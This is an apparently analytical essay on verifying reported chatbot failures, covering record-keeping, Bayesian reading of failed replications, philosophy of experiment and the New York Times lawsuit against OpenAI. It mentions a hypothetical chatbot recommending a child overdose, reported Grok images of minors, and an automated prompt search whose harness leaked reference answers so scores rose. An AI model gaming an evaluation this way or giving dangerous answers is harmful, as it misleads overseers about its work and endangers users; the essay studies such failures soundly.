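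Software security has a well-established system for reporting flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each CVE record identifies a known weakness and the software versions it affects, so people can check whether theirs is at risk. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that hosted AI lacks an equally reliable way to tie a finding to a version. In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could produce sexualized images of minors. Regulators in several places responded, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which later version fixed the problem.

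Until providers reliably disclose which model version they are serving, the best substitute is the exact time, product, plan and country, and a reporting form should have a separate field for each.

A public database such as the AI Incident Database can preserve news reports and help testers find earlier cases. But a news story may not include the full prompt or settings, so the database can't replace the original record. If whoever reported the failure is willing, the entry could link to the transcript or at least give its hash.

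### Privacy and disappearing chats

The most useful records often contain the most private information. The parent's transcript could reveal details about a child's health, and the saved memories might cover the parent's job or marriage. One solution is to keep a complete copy for the provider or a trusted investigator and publish an edited copy that marks every removal. The parent should hash the complete copy before editing it.

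Editing a transcript before publishing it can change the result. If a parent removes a child's name, testers who use the published transcript will send a different prompt. The parent can check whether this matters by running both versions the same number of times before publishing.

Terms that restrict benchmarking can change, so a tester should save the version in force when the failure is seen. Open Terms Archive, the project behind Duong's report, tracks such changes and may have an older copy if the tester forgets.

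Some chats leave almost no record to check. Meta announced a private mode for its WhatsApp chatbot on May 13, 2026 (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). These chats are temporary, and Meta can't read or save them, according to *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026). If the chatbot recommended an overdose in this mode, the parent would have to save the answer before it disappeared, and Meta would have no transcript to check the parent's copy against.

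## What does a failed replication refute, and what does it leave standing?

A failed replication can refute a claim about how often a chatbot fails now, under the conditions the tester tried. It can't show that the failure never happened, or distinguish a failure the provider has fixed from one somebody invented.

### Five claims in one report

The parent's post about the overdose could mean any of the five claims in the table. A null result (a batch of reruns with no failures) affects each claim differently. The table applies to batches large enough that at least one failure would almost always appear if the claimed rate were correct. For a rate of 2%, that takes about 150 reruns.

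| Claim | In the dose example | What the null result shows | What could refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened once | The chatbot gave this parent the overdose on December 1 | Almost nothing | The provider's record of the conversation, or signs of forgery |
| It happens at some rate | 2% of answers to this question contained the overdose that week | The rate is lower than 2% now, and was lower that week only if nothing has changed since | A null result from the same week or the same version |
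| It still happens | A parent who asks today could get the overdose | The failure is gone, or too rare for the batch to detect, under the tested conditions | Nothing completely, because no batch rules out every rate above zero |
| It shows a general weakness | The chatbot gets children's doses wrong | Little, if every rerun asked the same question | Very few failures across many medicines, weights and wordings |
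| It has a particular cause | Last week's update is responsible | Nothing about the cause | The same failure rate with and without the update |

A reported failure may have happened even if it no longer happens. On the evening of February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsense. 404 Media quotes an answer that included the words "any medical today to the field of data". The reporter tried ChatGPT the next morning and saw nothing wrong.

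The reporter's test was reasonable evidence of how ChatGPT was behaving that morning, but it was no evidence of how it had behaved the evening before. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company began investigating at 11:40 p.m., identified the problem seven minutes later, and at 7:14 a.m. reported that ChatGPT was working normally. Anyone who got sensible answers that morning and concluded that the screenshots were fake would have been wrong.

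A test during the evening could also have missed the failure. OpenAI traced the gibberish to an update that made some GPU programs produce incorrect results in certain hardware configurations, so the model picked slightly wrong tokens. A user whose request went to other hardware may have seen nothing unusual. The screenshots of gibberish were real, but anyone who took them as a sign that the model had lost the ability to write English was wrong about the cause.

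### What 50 clean reruns should change

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a null result should change someone's mind. They start with a probability for each explanation, E, and multiply it by the chance of seeing the result, R, if that explanation were true. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

P(E_i | R) = P(E_i) × P(R | E_i) / Σ_j P(E_j) × P(R | E_j)

Suppose the journalist asks the dose question 50 times in new chats, and every answer is safe. Before the test, the journalist thought there was a 50% chance that the report was genuine and the failure rate was still 2%, a 30% chance that it was genuine but the provider had since patched the failure, and a 20% chance that the parent had invented it. If the rate is still 2%, the chance of 50 safe answers is 0.98^50, or about 0.36. Under the other two explanations, it is 1. Multiplying each explanation's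 prior probability by its chance of producing 50 safe answers gives 0.18, 0.30 and 0.20. Dividing each product by their total of 0.68 gives the fourth column of the table.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of 50 safe answers | After 50 | After 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and unchanged at 2% | 50% | 36% | 27% | 5% |
| Genuine but since patched | 30% | 100% | 44% | 57% |
| Invented | 20% | 100% | 29% | 38% |

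The reruns are strong evidence against an unchanged failure. But a patch is still one and a half times as likely as an invention, as it was before the test, because both explanations predict the same safe answers. Even a million safe answers would leave the journalist at 60% for a patch and 40% for an invention.

The starting probabilities are guesses, and a different reader would choose others. Someone who started with a 60% chance of invention and split the rest evenly would end at 69% after 50 reruns. The journalist's estimate rose from 20% to 29%, so the same evidence raised both estimates by about nine points and left them almost as far apart as before.

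Records can separate the two explanations. Suppose 60% of honest parents could supply a share link to the conversation, and only 1% of forgers could produce a convincing one. If this parent supplies a link, the probability of invention falls from 29% to less than 1%. The link doesn't help the journalist decide whether the provider has patched the failure, since honest parents could supply one either way. To decide that, the journalist needs more reruns, a dated record of changes, or access to the old snapshot. Finding the overdose in the old snapshot would also make the parent's story more believable.

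For simplicity, the example assumes that the chatbot never makes a mistake that someone has invented. But someone could forge a screenshot of a mistake the chatbot does make. A replication that finds the overdose would then show that the failure occurs, but not that the parent's screenshot is genuine.

### What else the journalist was testing

The calculation also assumes that the journalist recreated the right conditions. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Physicists derive a prediction from the hypothesis and many other assumptions, including some about their instruments. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but not which.

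The journalist predicted an overdose somewhere in the batch because they assumed, besides the parent's honesty, that their account reached the same model, that the hidden instructions matched, that no earlier message mattered, that no filter had changed and that they would recognise a wrong dose. If each of these five assumptions independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. If the overdose can't appear unless all five hold, 50 safe answers lower the probability of an unchanged failure from 50% to 38%, rather than to the 27% that would follow if the five assumptions were certain.

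Duhem thought that logic alone could never show which assumption to give up, and that physicists had to rely on good sense. His argument applies to chatbots too, but much of the journalist's difficulty is only a lack of access. The provider can check several of the assumptions directly by looking up which model answered and which instructions it received.

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and other laboratories built detectors that found nothing. To know whether those detectors were good enough, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but to know that, they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. The parent and the journalist can get stuck the same way if the parent says a proper test would have found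 the overdose and the journalist says a proper test has just shown there isn't one.

In reply to Collins, the philosopher Allan Franklin pointed out that the physicists had calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses of known size. A tester can do something similar by mixing in a question the chatbot is known to get wrong, say, 10% of the time. If that failure turns up at about the expected rate, the sampling and grading work. If it never turns up, the test is faulty or the whole system has changed, and the safe answers about the dose are weaker evidence.

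This calibration can't cover conditions specific to the parent's account, such as a stored memory or a place in an experiment. Running the batch from that account comes closer to covering them. Collins's problem is also milder when everybody can recognise success, as with a laser that either produces a beam or doesn't. A tenfold overdose is nearly as easy to recognise, but people could argue for a long time over whether an answer was "too flattering".

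Psychologists distinguish direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a different way. Stefan Schmidt set out the distinction in *Shall We Really Do It Again?* (2009). A journalist who rewords the dose question and sends it through the API is doing a conceptual replication. If the answer is safe, the change of wording or channel could explain it, so the result is very weak evidence about what the parent saw.

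Hal Pashler and Christine Harris warned in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* (2012) that people tend to count a successful conceptual replication as support but blame a failed one on the change in method. People who believe the parent could easily make this mistake. Someone who gets a wrong dose for a different medicine after an hour of trying may post it as confirmation without mentioning the safe answers from the same hour.

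The distinction between direct and conceptual replication doesn't carry over completely to chatbots, because an outsider can rarely replicate a chatbot failure directly. A psychologist can often get a study's materials from the researchers who ran it, but the parent who reported the chatbot failure never saw the system prompt and can't pass it on. Nearly every outside test of a chatbot is therefore conceptual to some degree, and the tester should say which conditions they couldn't match.

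### How large was the original telescope?

Uri Simonsohn's *Small Telescopes* (2015) offers a way to judge a replication that finds nothing. The title refers to an astronomer who reports seeing a planet through a small telescope. If someone with a much larger telescope can't find it, a planet may still be there, but it is probably too faint for the first astronomer to have seen. Simonsohn therefore asks whether the replication rules out effects that the original study had at least a 33% chance of detecting. If so, the original study is no longer good evidence for the effect. Otherwise, the replication was too small to be conclusive.

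The rule makes the report too easy to dismiss if the tester treats the parent as the original study. The parent asked once, so they had a 33% chance of seeing the overdose only if the failure rate was 33%. At that rate, eight safe answers in a row would occur about 4% of the time (0.67^8), so eight safe reruns would rule it out. The journalist could then dismiss the report, even though a failure rate of 2% would produce eight safe answers 85% of the time.

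The journalist heard about this answer because it was wrong, and would not have heard from parents who got safe ones. The original sample should therefore include everyone who asked the question and would have posted the answer if it recommended an overdose, not just the parent who did. If 1,000 such parents asked, a failure rate of 0.04% would have given a 33% chance that at least one got such an answer. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 7,500 clean reruns, or 7.5 for every parent who asked. Usually only the provider knows how many people asked.

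Simonsohn's main point still applies. A clean batch of 20 reruns is too small to settle whether the rate is 2%.

### Is a claim empty if no null result can touch it?

A sceptic might object that no evidence could refute the parent's claim, because however many safe answers others collect, the parent can reply that the overdose happened anyway. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that observation can't refute a claim that something exists if the claim gives no place or time, so he did not count such claims as scientific.

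But the parent's claim is about one account, one question and one evening, and Popper thought claims tied to a specific place and time could be tested. Evidence about that evening can count against it. In the share link example, if the journalist asks for a link and the parent can't supply it, the probability that the parent invented the claim rises from 29% to 51%. It would rise much further if the provider found the conversation in its records and the dose in it was correct. Reruns can't test the claim this way because they produce new answers, and the claim is about an old one.

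The objection does work against vaguer claims. "This chatbot sometimes recommends overdoses" specifies no rate, wording or date, so it fits any result. Someone might claim a 2% failure rate, lower it to 0.1% after 150 safe answers, then say the failure affects only their own account. They can do this without contradicting themselves, but they give up most of what would worry other parents, and readers should judge the warning by what remains of it.

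### When a successful replication is wrong

A failure that is reproduced can also mislead, because the second test may repeat the first test's mistake. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) examined an apparent improvement in a small model trained on the biology of ageing. A program had searched for better ways to prompt the model and handle its answers, and found one that raised the score. The gain appeared again on a second set of questions.

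Later checks found that the software had been sending the model each question's reference answer, presented as one of the model's own earlier replies. Repeating the test couldn't reveal this because every request in both runs contained the answer. Separately, a corrected version of the test showed that the original settings produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions, so the new settings looked better mainly because the scoring program could read their answers.

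Xu and Chen then put known defects into a working test one at a time, and checked whether a replication with the same software gave the same distorted result. They counted a distortion as replicated only if it exceeded five percentage points in both runs, in the same direction and by a similar amount. This happened in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. Some of the remaining cases were inconclusive, so replication did not necessarily expose all of the other 11 defects.

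A result can also be repeatable and free of such defects but mean less than it seems to. Two automatically chosen prompts raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model by 34 percentage points, and by 30 and 32 points on separate questions. Yet the final accuracy was 54.0% and 54.5%, close to the 53.9% that the model would have scored by always giving the most successful fixed answer. With these prompts, the model answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time when asked whether someone would survive ten years.

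A test of the dose question could easily go wrong in the same way. A tester who rebuilds the parent's conversation might accidentally include the overdose itself as an earlier reply. The chatbot would then probably repeat it again and again, and a second tester who borrowed the script would confirm the finding. Reading the exact text the script sends would expose the mistake, as would comparing its token count with the expected number, one of the checks that helped Xu and Chen. It is also better for the second tester to write a new script.

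### The New York Times against OpenAI

OpenAI has accused the New York Times of reproducing a failure partly by putting the answer into the prompt. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, and attached Exhibit J, a set of outputs that reproduced its articles. Two weeks later, OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*). In a February 2024 motion, the company alleged that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts, excerpts from the articles, a bug and deceptive prompts to get those outputs, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI says the NYT hacked ChatGPT*.

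These objections affect some claims much more than others. If the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts, Exhibit J is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get an article, but it can still show that the models were able to reproduce one. An excerpt in the prompt supplies only its own words. If the output then continues the article word for word for a long passage, that text must have come from somewhere else, such as the training data or a web page the system had opened.

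More than two years after the complaint, OpenAI and the Times were still arguing over how the Times had made Exhibit J. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in March 2026 to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind it. Without them, OpenAI can't count the failed attempts. Rerunning the prompts today wouldn't show what happened in 2023 either, because OpenAI has since added a filter that blocks copied text.

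The dispute therefore moved from rerunning prompts to searching records of past conversations. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a September brief, says the company's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or about one in 830,000. Experts for the Times and the other publishers in the case found similar or lower rates. The longest copied passages that the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words.

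OpenAI also describes experiments by both sides:

| Who tested | What they did | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works, giving over 68,000 outputs | No copying |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts designed to force copying of 19 works | An average of 2.3% of the content of the works |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models or with special API settings | Partial copying of under 2.6% of works, averaging less than 4.4% of each |

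The null result in the first row is weaker than the number of outputs suggests. If the outputs were independent, zero failures in 68,000 would rule out only rates above about one in 23,000. At the rate in the conversation logs, 68,000 outputs would contain 0.08 cases on average, so finding none was very likely even if ordinary users sometimes get copied text. The prompts were about the publishers' works, which should make copying more likely than in an average chat, but we can't tell from the brief how much more likely.

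The other two rows support both sides. OpenAI can point out that it took extreme methods to extract small parts of a few works, and the publishers can point out that OpenAI's own expert extracted some. The evidence OpenAI cites fits both the claim that ChatGPT can reproduce the publishers' articles and the claim that ordinary users almost never see this. Even a tiny rate can also produce many cases. By OpenAI's count, over a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation and the rate in the sample still applied, about 1,200 conversations a week would contain copied text.

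### The fight over the logs

The publishers argue that the sample can't be trusted because OpenAI deleted or altered much of the evidence. The court first heard about the deletions in January 2025, according to an order by Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case (Wang, 2025, *Order*). On May 13 that year, she ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on.

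The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), which the publishers filed in July, alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some of them after the order, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million because, they say, OpenAI wrongly claimed that it couldn't easily search its logs. OpenAI then produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Wang called "unusable", and supplied a cleaner version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

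According to The New York Times, OpenAI also replaced about a tenth of the conversations in the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals. The replacements alone are unlikely to have turned a common failure into a rare one. If one conversation in every 1,000 had originally contained copied text, the full sample would have had 20,000 cases. The conversations that were not replaced had a rate of only about one in 830,000, so nearly all of the 20,000 cases would have had to be among the two million that were replaced, at a rate of about one in 100.

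The publishers' stronger point is that the sample could not include deleted or temporary chats, and people trying to get around a paywall may have been more likely than others to delete their chats or use temporary ones. The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. The 24 cases include only word-for-word copying, while the lawsuit also covers close summaries.

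In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million surviving logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs are better evidence than any new test of what ChatGPT did before OpenAI changed it.

OpenAI disputes the publishers' account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that in August the company accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI has also alleged that the Times failed to keep its own records. Wang (2025), in *Opinion & Order re*, describes a claim that about five months of logs are missing from ChatExplorer, the newspaper's internal tool for using OpenAI's models.

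The central questions were still open in early November. The judge had not ruled on the requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists rulings in the company's favour but mentions no ruling on the July motion for sanctions. Even a summary judgment ruling might not settle how often ChatGPT copied articles because, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the publishers' motion covers only training.

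### Who should have to prove what?

Normally the person who makes a claim has to support it. That works badly when a user reports a chatbot failure and only the provider has the records, since the provider can wait for others to try the prompt, see no failure and lose interest. Users of Claude Code complained for weeks in 2026 before Anthropic confirmed that its own changes had caused the problems.

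American courts have a rule for lost evidence that partly corrects this. As The New York Times explains, if a party loses electronic records it should have kept and this harms the other side, a court can order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can presume they were unfavourable to it. The publishers want Wang to go that far and find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying.

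Missing records should usually count for less outside a courtroom than inside one. They are evidence against a provider only if it would be more likely to withhold or lose them when the report is true. Suppose a company stays silent about 90% of genuine reports but only 60% of invented ones, because it likes to expose fakes. After 50 safe answers, its silence would lower the probability that the parent invented the story from 29% to 22%. If the company never comments on individual cases, its silence doesn't change the probability. A court has another reason to presume that missing records would have hurt the company, which is to stop companies from profiting by destroying evidence. That reason holds even when the presumption turns out to be false.

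The main argument against asking providers for more is privacy. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected to handing over 20 million private conversations when more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. The courts overruled the objection, even though it has force against a search through strangers' chats. It has much less force when a parent asks the company to look up the parent's own conversation, because the parent has consented, the search covers one account, and the company only has to confirm or deny that it sent the answer in the screenshot.

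In a fair division, the parent would supply the conversation, the time and the account, and give the provider permission to check its records. The provider would then report what it finds, or say that it no longer has the records. Deleting the conversation under an ordinary privacy policy isn't a sign of guilt. But if the provider's reruns don't reproduce the failure, it shouldn't present them as proof that the parent lied. Signed answers of the kind Ristea and Mavroudis describe would help, because the parent could keep the proof and the provider could still delete the chat.

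The burden of proof should also depend on who is making the claim. A company that calls a screenshot fake is itself making a claim and should give its reasons, as OpenAI did with the supposed Russian troll. A company that announces a fix should publish failure rates from before and after it, on new questions as well as the famous one. A newspaper that says a chatbot reproduces its articles should release its prompts and the number of attempts, because it has those records.
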